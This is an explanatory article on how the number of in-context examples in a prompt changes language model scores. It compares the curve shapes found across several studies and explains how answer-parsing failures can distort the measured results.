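# How the number of in-context examples affects language model performance, and why the best number differs between models

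## In-context examples and the curves they produce

A large language model is a program that continues a text supplied by its user, called the prompt, by producing what is likely to come next. A plain instruction is often enough to get the model to do a task, but the user can also include worked examples, each with its right answer, followed by a new case for the model to complete. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model follows the examples in the prompt, and nothing in the model itself changes. The practice spread after OpenAI presented its model GPT-3 in 2020. Users have to choose how many examples to include, and including as many as will fit is the right choice for some models but a bad one for others.

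### One prompt at three lengths

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) tested five models on sorting news articles from AG News, a standard collection, into four categories. The illustration below follows that paper's prompt layout, but its articles are invented. Without examples, the prompt contains an instruction and the article to sort.

```
Sort the article into one category: World, Sports, Business
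or Science/Technology. Give the category name only.

Article: A chipmaker's shares fell after it delayed its newest processor.
Category:
```

With one example it becomes:

```
Sort the article into one category: World, Sports, Business
or Science/Technology. Give the category name only.

Article: The airline reported its first annual profit since the merger.
Category: Business

Article: A chipmaker's shares fell after it delayed its newest processor.
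Category:
```

And with four:

```
Sort the article into one category: World, Sports, Business
or Science/Technology. Give the category name only.

Article: The airline reported its first annual profit since the merger.
Category: Business

Article: Two neighbouring states reopened their border after eleven years.
Category: World

Article: The visitors scored twice in the last ten minutes to reach the final.
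Category: Sports

Article: A probe sent back the first close images of the asteroid's far side.
Category: Science/Technology

Article: A chipmaker's shares fell after it delayed its newest processor.
Category:
```

An example is one input together with its answer, placed before the question. The example count, k, is 0, 1 and 4 in these prompts. Many papers use "demonstration" or "shot" instead of "example", hence the terms zero-shot (k = 0), few-shot (roughly 1 to 20) and many-shot (dozens to thousands). These ranges are approximate and vary between papers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, used "few-shot" for as many examples as the prompt could hold, typically 10 to 100.

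What a prompt can hold depends on the model's context window, the largest amount of text it can process at once. The unit is the token, a word or a piece of a word. As Dwivedi and Soni's template makes plain, length grows in a straight line with k:

prompt length ≈ instruction + question + k × (average length of an example)

Suppose the instruction takes 25 tokens, the final article 45 and each example 50. A prompt with four examples is then 270 tokens long, and GPT-3's 2,048-token window has room for 39 examples. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) lists windows of 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and even the small Llama 3.2 3B. These windows can hold more than 2,500 such examples, so space no longer determines how many to use.

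The best count, k*, is the number of examples at which a given model scores highest on a given task, with a given method of choosing the examples. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025) reports that a single example could greatly improve or reduce performance on nearly every model and dataset tested, depending on which example it was. A model's best count therefore means very little unless the task and selection method are specified.

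The score is usually accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, or F1. For one category, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. For the category "Sports", precision is the share of the model's "Sports" answers that are right, and recall is the share of sports articles that the model labels "Sports". Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all categories, and it counts each category equally, however rare it is.

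### How a transformer processes the prompt

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer represents each token of the prompt as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises these vectors in a stack of layers. The stack can have 12 to 96 layers or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). Attention is the step within each layer that moves information from one token to another. In Jurafsky and Martin's simplified version, the new vector for token i is a weighted average, aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼxⱼ, where the sum covers token i and every token before it. The weight αᵢⱼ is larger when the vectors for tokens i and j match more closely, and the softmax function makes the weights add up to 1. Real models compare and sum transformed versions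 of the vectors, and they compute several such averages in parallel, so that one can capture grammar, for example, while another captures repeated patterns.

In the four-example prompt above, the model predicts the answer from the vector at the last token, the colon after the final "Category". By the last layer, that vector contains information from the instruction, the four solved articles and the unsolved one, and the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token, including "Business" and "Science". Adding examples changes what goes into the averages but not the model's weights, the numbers (often billions) learned in training that determine how the model compares and combines vectors. These weights are different from the attention shares, which the model computes afresh for each prompt. Because the weights don't change, the model keeps nothing from the examples after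 it answers, and the prompt for the next question has to include them all again.

### Why people expected more examples to help

The expectation that more examples improve performance came partly from ordinary machine learning, where programs train on examples. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines a learning curve as a plot of performance on new cases against the number of training examples. In theory, each point is an average over many training sets of the same size, since any single set may be unusually good or bad. People usually assume that performance keeps improving as data is added, with each further batch helping less than the last. It is expected to improve because more data generally reduces the error in whatever the program estimates from it.

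The assumption that more data steadily improves performance, with diminishing returns, has exceptions even among conventional classifiers. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, built a database of learning curves for 24 kinds of classifier and found that about 14 percent of the curves either got worse somewhere or failed to show steadily diminishing returns, by a statistically significant margin. Whether more data helped depended on the learner as well as the data, with the share of such curves ranging from 1.5 percent for decision trees to 58 percent for one type of support vector machine.

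The analogy is even weaker for examples in a prompt. Training on an example changes the model's weights, so the example can then be discarded, whereas an in-context example leaves the weights unchanged and stays in the input for every question. Dwivedi and Soni argue that in-context examples work less as a training signal than as a sample of typical inputs, a template for the answer's format and a list of the permitted labels. If that is right, the first few examples may provide much of the benefit, because once the prompt includes all four category names in the right format, repeating them adds little.

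The other source of the expectation was GPT-3. Brown and colleagues tested it with no examples, one example and many, and scores generally rose. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, went from 64.3 percent to 68.0 and then 71.2. On an artificial task, recovering a word with random punctuation or spaces inserted between its letters, accuracy went from about 8 percent to 45 and then 67. Their best-known curve plots the average score on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks, against the number of examples, k. It climbs steadily to k = 32, where the examples stopped fitting reliably into the context window. Larger models also gained more from examples than smaller ones, which suggested that the effect would keep growing.

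Those curves average eight tasks, so they can rise even when performance on one task falls. On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, GPT-3 scored 51.4 percent with no examples, 53.2 with one and 51.5 with many. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, one example lowered the score. Brown and colleagues wrote that larger values of k were "usually but not always better", and where they could, they tried several values on separate data before choosing one. GPT-3's small context window also left performance at a hundred or a thousand examples untested. According to Tang and colleagues, the persistent assumption that more examples help began with GPT-3, and the short windows of early models led researchers to choose better examples rather than test larger numbers of them.

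### Five shapes

When researchers plot a model's score against k, the result usually resembles one of five shapes. The scores in this table are invented percentages.

| Shape | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | Best count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 52 | 58 | 66 | 73 | 79 | 64, or beyond |
| Plateau | 52 | 68 | 77 | 78 | 78 | 4 is enough |
| Inverted U | 52 | 66 | 78 | 71 | 60 | 4 |
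| U | 80 | 67 | 61 | 70 | 76 | 0 |
| Falling from zero | 80 | 74 | 69 | 63 | 58 | 0 |

A rising curve is still going up at the largest count tested, so the best count is at least that large, but its exact value is unknown. A plateau is a range of counts over which the score changes by no more than measurement error. The highest score may fall anywhere on the plateau by chance, so the sensible choice is the smallest count on it. An inverted-U curve rises, peaks and falls. A U-shaped curve drops and then recovers, and its best count depends on how far it recovers. If the fourth row had ended at 85 instead of 76, the best count would have been 64 instead of 0. The last shape starts at its highest score and falls with every added example.

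All five curves occur in real models. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion online, several models levelled off after about 32 examples when they had only two answers to choose from, but all of them were still improving at 128 when there were more categories. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports an inverted U for each of four small models on mathematics problems. Llama 3.3 70B followed a U on Dwivedi and Soni's news task, where its macro F1 fell from 0.91 with no examples to 0.64 with two, then rose to 0.79 with five. When Tang and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B to classify software requirements, it got worse from the start on the larger of their two datasets.

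The apparent shape of a curve depends on which values of k were tested. Without the last two columns of scores in the table, the first three rows all look like rising curves, so an experimenter who stops at four examples cannot tell them apart. Going straight from 0 to 16 examples would miss the bottom of the U-shaped curve.

Many papers, especially theoretical ones, plot error rather than performance, which turns every curve upside down. Here "up" always means better. The inverted-U row of the table, written as error, becomes 48, 34, 22, 29, 40, which is a U. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee (2024) discuss an "early ascent" in the risk, or expected error, as examples accumulate. The model gets worse before it gets better, so their early ascent is the U-shaped curve of the table. For ordinary learning curves, Yan and colleagues use "dipping" to mean that the error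 first falls and then rises for good, which is an inverted U in performance. Their "peaking" refers to a peak in the error.

### Where a curve bends

Dwivedi and Soni tested five models on the same 200 articles. Two models did best with no examples, two with two examples, and one with eight, so a number that helped one model hurt another.

Each additional example gives the model more information. In the sample prompt, the story about the chipmaker could be classed as business or technology, and a similar story with its answer would show where the line between them falls. The new example may also add noise, if it has the wrong label or is so untypical that it points the model towards the wrong category. It always makes the prompt longer, so the model has to find the parts that matter in more text. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) lists much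 the same dangers, drawn from earlier work: surplus examples may lengthen the input, introduce noise and dilute the informative ones.

The change in score from the k-th example is then

change = gain from information − loss from noise − loss from length

and the curve turns down where the two losses together outgrow the gain. Some made-up arithmetic shows how easily models can part ways. Let the k-th example add 8/k points of information, so that the first is worth 8 points and the eighth is worth 1, and let every example cost half a point in noise and length. The sixteenth example breaks even, and the score peaks there, about 19 points above where it started. Now give a second model the same gains but a cost of 2 points per example. It peaks at four, not quite 9 points up. A third model knows the task so well already that the k-th example adds only 0.4/k points. At the first model's cost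 of half a point, it loses from the very first example, and its best count is zero.

By that arithmetic, the third model need not be a poor one, and it may well have the highest score of the three. A U-shaped curve requires a further explanation, because early examples lower the score overall and later ones raise it, so the gain cannot simply shrink from one example to the next.

Models can differ in all three terms. Tang and colleagues, for instance, attribute the turning point to how well a model handles long prompts and how relevant the examples are, so their explanation involves the losses as much as the gain. But a curve shows only the sum of the terms. Two models may both peak at four examples, one because it had nothing more to learn from a fifth and the other because it handles long prompts badly. To separate the terms, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others constant.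 Using filler text in place of further examples adds length without information, and pairing the same inputs with wrong answers adds noise while barely changing the length.

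## What the measurements show: peaks, plateaus and steady gains

In most published measurements, researchers test several models on one task with different numbers of examples and plot the scores. The plots can show where performance peaks but not why, because they don't separate the gains and losses from adding examples. The results look contradictory. Some researchers found that around ten examples worked best, while others still saw gains at two thousand.

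### Seven models on one task

Tang and colleagues tested how well seven instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow plain instructions) could classify software requirements as functional or non-functional. A functional requirement describes something the program does, such as sending a receipt, and a non-functional one describes a quality, such as responding within two seconds. The requirements came from the small, widely used PROMISE collection and the larger PURE collection, which has 6,118 labelled sentences. They tested each model with eight different numbers of examples between 0 and 160.

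Tang and colleagues also compared three ways of picking the examples. One was random. Another turned every sentence into a vector and took the examples whose vectors lay closest to the new sentence. The last, TF-IDF, compared the words themselves and gave more weight to rare ones. TF-IDF worked best for every model except Llama 3.2 3B, which did best with random examples. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights.)

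With TF-IDF, the seven models produced four different shapes on PURE:

- GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B peaked at about 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined.
- DeepSeek-V3 rose and levelled off.
- Mistral 7B kept improving as the examples increased.
- Llama 3.2 3B, as already mentioned, got worse from the start.

The examples came nowhere near filling the models' context windows. PURE's labelled sentences average about 15 words, with a little over 90,000 words in total, so 20 examples come to about 300 words and 160 examples to about 2,400. GPT-4o's score was already falling while almost all of its context window was unused.

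A small model became competitive when given the right number of examples. Tang and colleagues retested each model on PROMISE with its best number of examples, using ten-fold cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of the data in turn. They scored the models by weighted F1, an average that gives common categories more weight. With 10 to 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 95 percent, level with DeepSeek-V3, which is more than eighty times its size, and ahead of GPT-4o at 93. The curves come from a single split of the data, so the exact position of each peak is less certain than these scores.

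The same models gave different curves when they sorted the PROMISE requirements into twelve detailed categories. DeepSeek-V3 improved noticeably between 120 and 160 examples, and the two GPT models held fairly steady. Scores for both Llamas and Gemma fell steeply. Llama 3.2 3B tended to assign several categories to one requirement, and it became much worse beyond 80 examples. Mistral's weighted F1 stayed level, but its macro F1 rose and then fell. The later examples apparently made it less accurate on the rare categories, which have little effect on weighted F1.

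Tang and colleagues then relabelled PROMISE to follow the latest version of ISO 25010, an international standard for software quality. Every model now peaked with fewer examples, and GPT-4o reached 90.5 percent, up from 76 percent on the old labels. The researchers argue that the new categories fit what the models had learned in training, so the models needed to learn less from the examples. This is plausible and agrees with the idea that a model's best count falls as its prior knowledge grows. But the relabelling also cut the categories from twelve to nine and removed some ambiguous ones, so even a model that had never seen the standard should need fewer examples.

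### Peaks in the hundreds

Other researchers found peaks at much higher numbers of examples. *AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mainly presents a method for choosing how many examples to use for each question, but it also reports results at fixed counts up to 1,024. The scores below are for Qwen2.5 7B, in percent. They use exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer. A dash means that the computer ran out of memory.

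| Task | k = 0 | k = 8 | k = 256 | k = 512 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 16.9 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 54.2 | 55.0 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 20.3 | 54.1 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 29.8 | 31.8 | 56.0 | 52.2 | – |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 9.5 | 8.9 | 30.9 | 23.6 | – |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 13.6 | 10.7 | 14.6 | 45.6 | – |
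| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.6 | 30.5 | 45.0 | 58.1 | – |
| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 1.2 | 35.0 | 48.3 | 23.2 | – |

A single model produced nearly every shape of curve, depending on the task. Its scores rose and then fell on QNLI, PIQA and MathQA, while its CoLA score was still rising slowly at 1,024 examples. On GSM8K, the score was down 15 points at eight examples and fully recovered only after 256. Results differed even between the two maths tasks. Between 256 and 512 examples, the score rose 13 points on GSM8K and fell 25 on MathQA.

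CoLA and QNLI questions have only two possible answers, so guessing should score about 50 percent. Without examples, Qwen scored 16.9 on CoLA and 20.3 on QNLI, so it must often have answered in a form that exact match rejects. Much of the early rise probably comes from the examples showing the expected form. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the fall on QNLI after 256 examples reflects worse judgement or a return of badly formed answers.

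The way examples were chosen could change whether adding more raised or lowered the score. Ou and colleagues repeated part of the test with BM25, a search method that ranks examples by the words they share with the question. With BM25, the GSM8K score fell from 45.6 to 30.1 between 256 and 512 examples, whereas in the table it rises over the same interval.

The best number of examples also differed between models on the same task. On QNLI, Qwen2.5 7B did best with 256 examples and Llama 3.2 3B with 512. OpenPangu 1B, a very small model, did best with 8, though Ou and colleagues report its scores only for 0, 8 and 128. Llama's scores ranged from 50.8 to 57.9 percent, never far above guessing, so its peak means little. OpenPangu's decline is harder to dismiss because it also appeared on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, where the model scored 68.7 percent with no examples, 67.9 with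 8 and 18.2 with 128.

*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* gives firmer evidence that the downturns are real. Its experiments repeated every measurement 20 times, so a single unlucky set of examples can't explain them. The performance of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini rose, peaked and then declined on MagpieMath, a collection of mathematics problems generated by another model. A further experiment went up to 1,300 examples with versions of Qwen2.5 7B and 14B built to accept a million tokens. The performance of both dropped sharply beyond about 900 examples, though the 14B model stayed ahead throughout.

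The same work compared examples in the prompt with instruction tuning, which changes the model's weights. Three examples in the prompt worked as well as tuning on 5,000 problems. With more data, tuning kept improving the model, while the prompted scores declined. So the additional problems were still useful for tuning, but the model could not make good use of them in the prompt.

A few examples can also hurt a small model when each one is long and messy. In a set of competitive games, models could consult up to three of their own earlier games before playing. Qwen2.5 1.5B won 45 percent of its Stratego games without these examples and 20 percent with them, while the 32B version rose from 60 percent to 80. Each figure comes from only 20 games, so a 20-point change is a difference of four games. But across all six types of game, the smallest model generally got worse, while the larger ones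 improved on most.

### Translating code and languages

Code can be tested more strictly than most text because a compiler either accepts a program or rejects it. In *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails*, Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues (2026) had three of Google's Gemini models translate programs between six programming languages. They used 0, 5, 25, 125 and 625 randomly chosen examples, and each model translated 6,000 programs at each count.

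The share of translations that compiled peaked at 5 to 25 examples in all three models. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash both peaked at 61.8 percent, with 25 examples. By 625 examples, the share for some models had fallen almost to its starting level. Each figure is based on 6,000 programs, so the choice of test programs accounts for little more than one percentage point either way. The same pattern appeared even between languages with similar syntax, such as Java and C#, which the models translated most successfully.

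Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues call this measure Pass@1. That name usually refers to passing a set of tests, but here it means only that the program compiles. They also ran the programs on test inputs, because a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. The share of fully correct translations fell from its peak in all three models too, as more programs crashed or gave wrong output.

BLEU, a standard measure of text similarity in translation, counts the short sequences of words that an output shares with a reference. Gemini 1.5 Flash's BLEU score was still rising slightly at 625 examples. For the same outputs, the best count was therefore 625 by BLEU but 25 by the compiler, which is the better measure for anyone who wants working code.

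*Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026) tested translation between human languages with prompts of up to a million tokens, starting with 128 tokens of space for examples and doubling it at each step. It covered Javanese and Sundanese, which have little translated text, and used two models of similar size built for million-token prompts, a version of Qwen2.5 7B and Nvidia's Nemotron 8B. Some prompts contained sentence pairs, with English or Indonesian as the other language. Others contained only ordinary web text in Javanese or Sundanese, or instructions with their answers in those languages.

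According to Salim and colleagues, the gains largely stopped between 16,384 and 65,536 tokens. One of their sample prompts fits eight English–Javanese pairs into 1,024 tokens, so the gains stopped at roughly 130 to 500 pairs. Scores then dropped in the upper half of the context window. Qwen sometimes scored lower than it did without examples, and its outputs suddenly became longer, a sign that it no longer processed the prompt normally.

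Their detailed scores show a difference between the models that this summary leaves out. They list the best result for each combination of model, measure, type of example and direction of translation, which makes 32 results per model. Qwen reached 29 of its 32 best scores at 131,000 or 262,000 tokens. Nemotron reached 31 of its 32 at about 33,000 tokens or fewer, and some at only 256 or 512. Qwen was probably still improving a little after 65,000 tokens, because on a flat plateau its best scores would be scattered by chance instead of clustered at the high end.

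Nemotron was also the better translator before it saw any examples. From Javanese into English, it scored about 0.49 on chrF++, a measure of overlapping characters and words that runs from 0 to 1, while Qwen scored 0.40. The best sentence pairs raised both models' scores by roughly 0.03 to 0.04 in that direction, but Nemotron needed far less text to get its gain. Its greater prior knowledge may explain this, but the comparison covers only two models, which also differ in design and training.

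The kind of example also mattered. Sentence pairs generally helped most, and ordinary web text helped least. Instructions and answers in Javanese or Sundanese, with no translation, did about as well as at least one of the two kinds of sentence pair. The authors suggest that the layout of the examples, or the larger amount of text in the target language, may have made up for the missing translations.

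### Curves that keep rising

Gains from large numbers of examples are just as well documented. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues began the systematic study of such prompts with *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). According to Salim and colleagues, it tested prompts with up to hundreds of examples and found strong gains on many tasks, including translation into low-resource languages. It also found that scores on some tasks peaked before the largest number of examples.

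*Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports gains with images. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked on 14 datasets, which included everyday photographs, medical scans, aerial images and pictures of molecules. Going from fewer than 100 examples to as many as almost 2,000 brought substantial improvements on all 14. On many of them Gemini's gains were log-linear up to the largest count, meaning that each doubling of the examples added about the same number of points:

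score(k) ≈ a + b ln k

Here b sets how fast the score climbs. The k-th example adds about b/k points, so if each example also took away a fixed c points, the score would peak at k* = b/c. Gemini's curve is still log-linear at 2,000 examples, so its peak must lie well beyond 2,000, which means c was almost zero. The two models scored about the same without examples, yet Gemini gained more from the same number of examples on most datasets, so a model's starting score is not enough to predict its curve.

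The most detailed evidence for rising curves comes from sorting text into many categories. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) used five classification datasets, ranging from TREC, which sorts questions into 6 types, to Clinic-150, which sorts users' requests into 151. They also used SAMSum, a set of conversations to summarise. Their main models were three versions of Llama 2 7B with context windows of 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens, along with Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They tested the models on 250 questions per dataset and averaged the results over ten random selections of examples. They also restricted the models to valid category names, so that no answer would be marked wrong only because of its form.

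Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 raised the accuracy of the Llama 2 version with the longest context window by an average of 36.8 points across the five classification datasets. The largest gain was 50.8 points. In some cases, accuracy was still rising after 2,000 examples. The gains come partly from covering more categories. Ten examples can illustrate at most ten of Clinic-150's 151 categories, while 1,000 can include six or seven examples of each.

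Bertsch and colleagues also checked whether filling the context window ever lowered scores. With randomly selected examples, the largest number of examples gave the best score in 16 of 30 combinations of model and dataset. In the other 14, it scored at most 2.3 points below the best. These drops were concentrated in TREC and its 50-category version, while on Clinic-150 four of the five models did best with as many examples as would fit. A larger drop, from 90.8 to 85.6 percent, occurred on TREC when BM25 chose the examples for the Llama 2 version with the shortest window. BM25 adds the closest matches first, so each further example tends to be less relevant than the last.

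Stronger models had less to gain from more examples. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150. Both models' accuracy rose at first, then levelled off fairly early. The models were free to answer with invalid category names, and at least part of the improvement came from inventing fewer categories. The number of invented categories kept falling after accuracy had stopped rising.

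### Choosing examples matters less in long prompts

When a prompt contains few examples, the choice of examples can affect performance more than their number. On Banking-77, a set of customers' questions to a bank in 77 categories, Bertsch and colleagues found that a single example chosen by BM25 beat a random one by 51.5 points. With 1,500 examples, the advantage fell to 4.9 points. The order of the examples also mattered less, with reshuffling 1,000 examples changing fewer than half as many answers as reshuffling ten.

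*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) supports this with a wider comparison of selection methods. In most of its many-shot tests, random examples did as well as examples picked by methods designed for short prompts. When a task had too few examples to fill the context window, generating more examples improved performance significantly. This approach suits tasks where the model can still learn from more examples, but not a model already past its peak.

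A fixed random set of examples also has a practical advantage, because the computer can process it once and reuse the result for every question. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, give this as one reason why users of very long prompts often settle for such a set. They got better results by adding a few examples similar to each question to a large, fixed random set. Choosing relevant examples therefore still helps somewhat at these lengths, even if most of the examples can be random.

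The order of examples can affect accuracy even in a long prompt. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 Clinic-150 examples by category, the accuracy of a Llama 2 model fell by 25.7 points compared with the same examples in mixed order. An experimenter who happened to use a sorted file could easily mistake such a loss for the effect of too many examples.

### Many categories do not guarantee a gain

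*Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, also using tasks with very many categories. It introduced LongICLBench, a benchmark with one to five examples per category, and found that longer prompts did not always help.

Bertsch and colleagues reply that performance on the tasks behind this result was already poor or falling in short prompts. On TacRED, where the model must identify how two names in a sentence are related, they saw performance fall as the number of examples rose from 1 to 10. On Discovery, it was close to zero at every prompt length. They left such tasks out of their own study. Both groups tested Banking-77 and saw performance improve with more examples.

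It is reasonable to leave out tasks that a model can't do with ten examples, because a poor score with a thousand is weak evidence about the effect of context length. But leaving them out also makes rising curves more likely among the remaining tasks. Bertsch and colleagues showed that more examples help when a model can already use a few. Their results do not imply that a user facing a new task with many categories can expect a gain.

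### What separates the rising curves from the falling ones

The table gathers the clearest cases.

| Task | Model | Range of k | Shape | Best count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software requirements (PURE), 2 categories | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B | 0–160 | Inverted U | About 5–20 |
| Same | DeepSeek-V3 | 0–160 | Plateau | Start of the plateau |
| Same | Mistral 7B | 0–160 | Rising | 160 or beyond |
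| Same | Llama 3.2 3B | 0–160 | Falling from zero | 0 |
| Mathematics (MagpieMath) | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, million-token versions | Up to 1,300 | Sharp late fall | No more than about 900 |
| QNLI, 2 answers | Qwen2.5 7B | 0–1,024 | Inverted U | 256 |
| CoLA, 2 answers | Qwen2.5 7B | 0–1,024 | Rising, slowly after 512 | 1,024 or beyond |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Qwen2.5 7B | 0–512 | U | 512 or beyond |
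| Code translation (share that compiles) | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0–625 | Inverted U | 25 |
| Javanese and Sundanese translation | Qwen2.5 7B, million-token version | 0 to about 1 million tokens | Slow rise, then a fall | Mostly 131,000–262,000 tokens |
| Same | Nemotron 8B | 0 to about 1 million tokens | Early plateau, then a fall | Mostly 33,000 tokens or fewer |
| User requests (Clinic-150), 151 categories | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B | Up to the model's limit | Rising | Largest tested |
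| Same | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | 50–3,000 | Plateau | Early in the range |
| Images, 14 datasets | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Up to almost 2,000 | Rising on many | Largest tested |

The newest models tested in these studies were released in 2025, so the best example counts in the table may not carry over to today's frontier models.

The shape of the curve depends on both the model and the task. Qwen2.5 7B produced an inverted U on QNLI and a U on GSM8K, and seven models produced four different shapes on PURE. The most consistent difference between these combinations is how much the model still has to learn. Curves rose furthest where the examples introduced dozens of categories that the model could not have guessed. They flattened or peaked early where the model needed little new information, as with two familiar kinds of requirement or with popular programming languages. This would also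 explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet levelled off on the dataset where smaller models kept improving. It does not explain the results on MagpieMath, where tuning showed that there was still something to learn from the problems.

Part of the disagreement disappears when the prompts are measured in tokens. The code examples were about 880 tokens each, while a Clinic-150 example is about 22. The peak at 25 code examples and the curve still rising at 1,000 Clinic-150 examples therefore both correspond to prompts of roughly 22,000 tokens. Length can't be the whole explanation, however, because performance began to fall after a few hundred words for four of the models on PURE.

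The studies also differ in where their examples came from. Salim and colleagues took their examples from one collection and their test sentences from another. They argue that earlier work drew both from the same source, which gave large prompts a hidden advantage that users may not have in practice. Bertsch and colleagues drew both from the same datasets, and performance rose as they added examples. However, performance fell with more examples on MagpieMath, even though its examples and test problems also shared a source.

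The two groups also differ in scoring. Bertsch and colleagues prevented their main models from giving invalid answers, so their curves reflect only the choice between valid categories. Ou and colleagues required an exact match, and Tang and colleagues' test did not stop Llama 3.2 3B from naming several categories at once. Under those conditions, a score can fall because the model chose worse, or because it chose just as well but wrote its answer in a form the scoring did not accept.

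## When a bend in the curve is a measurement error

A model's score can change with the number of examples while its ability stays the same, and badly formatted answers are only one reason. The examples used at one count may happen to be worse than those used at another, or the test may be too small to separate neighbouring scores. Dwivedi and Soni's experiment on news classification had several of these problems. It also produced the clearest U-shaped curve so far, for Llama 3.3 70B, so it matters how much of that curve is real.

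### Five curves from 200 articles

Dwivedi and Soni tested each model on their 200 articles with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 examples, and limited every answer to 20 tokens. These are the macro F1 scores:

| Model | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
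| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

The first two models' scores barely changed, and even their best scores were not significantly higher than their scores without examples (p = 0.23 and p = 0.12). Dwivedi and Soni estimate that they would have needed at least 700 articles to detect gains that small. The three Llama models' scores changed far more, and the random choice of articles can't explain those changes.

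### Answers that the scoring program cannot read

A parser is the part of the scoring program that extracts the answer from the model's output. When it finds none, the result is a parse failure, and the answer counts as wrong. If the parser fails on a share f of the outputs, and the model is right in a share a of the rest, then

measured accuracy = a × (1 − f)

The curve can therefore bend because f changes with k, even if a does not. This happened with Llama 3.3 70B. Dwivedi and Soni's first parser failed on about a fifth of the model's answers with no examples and on three quarters with five, so they wrote a second parser and scored the model again. The last row below shows the measured accuracy of a hypothetical model that gets 90 percent of its readable answers right however many examples it is given.

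| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse failures, first parser | 19.5% | 40% | 62% | 75% | 76% | 51.5% |
| Parse failures, second parser | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| F1, first parser | 0.796 | 0.542 | 0.366 | 0.304 | 0.256 | 0.513 |
| F1, second parser | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |
| Accuracy with a = 0.9 and the first parser's failures | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

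The hypothetical row follows the first parser's scores closely, so parse failures alone could have produced almost all of the original curve, including its U shape. At five examples, changing the parser raised F1 from 0.256 to 0.785, about twice the largest change from varying the number of examples. With the second parser, the curve is still U-shaped, but its lowest point is at two examples instead of five.

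As printed, the first parser should have handled the example Dwivedi and Soni give of an answer it couldn't parse. It searches for a category name anywhere in the answer, ignoring case, so it would have found "World" at the end of the example's one long sentence. That sentence is also about 25 tokens long, so the 20-token limit should have cut it off before the model named a category.

The scores don't fit the printed code either, because the two printed parsers cannot have produced both sets. The second parser can accept only one kind of answer that the first rejects, a different spelling of the science label, such as "Science & Technology" for "Science/Technology". At five examples it accepted 148 answers that the first had rejected, yet only 51 of the 200 articles were about science. At least 97 of those answers would then be wrong, and macro F1 could not exceed about 0.50, well short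 of the reported 0.785. Dwivedi and Soni mention exact matching when they explain the failures, so the original parser may have accepted only a bare category name. The corrected scores may still be right, but readers cannot confirm them from the printed code.

Gemini and GPT-4o-mini had no parse failures. Dwivedi and Soni do not give the rates for Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 4 Scout, though they blame badly formed answers for the 8B model's low scores at zero and eight examples. If they are right, its inverted U mostly reflects how often it answered in the required form. Their other suggestion, that eight examples overwhelmed the model's context capacity, is unlikely because eight short news articles come to only a few hundred tokens, a tiny part of its window.

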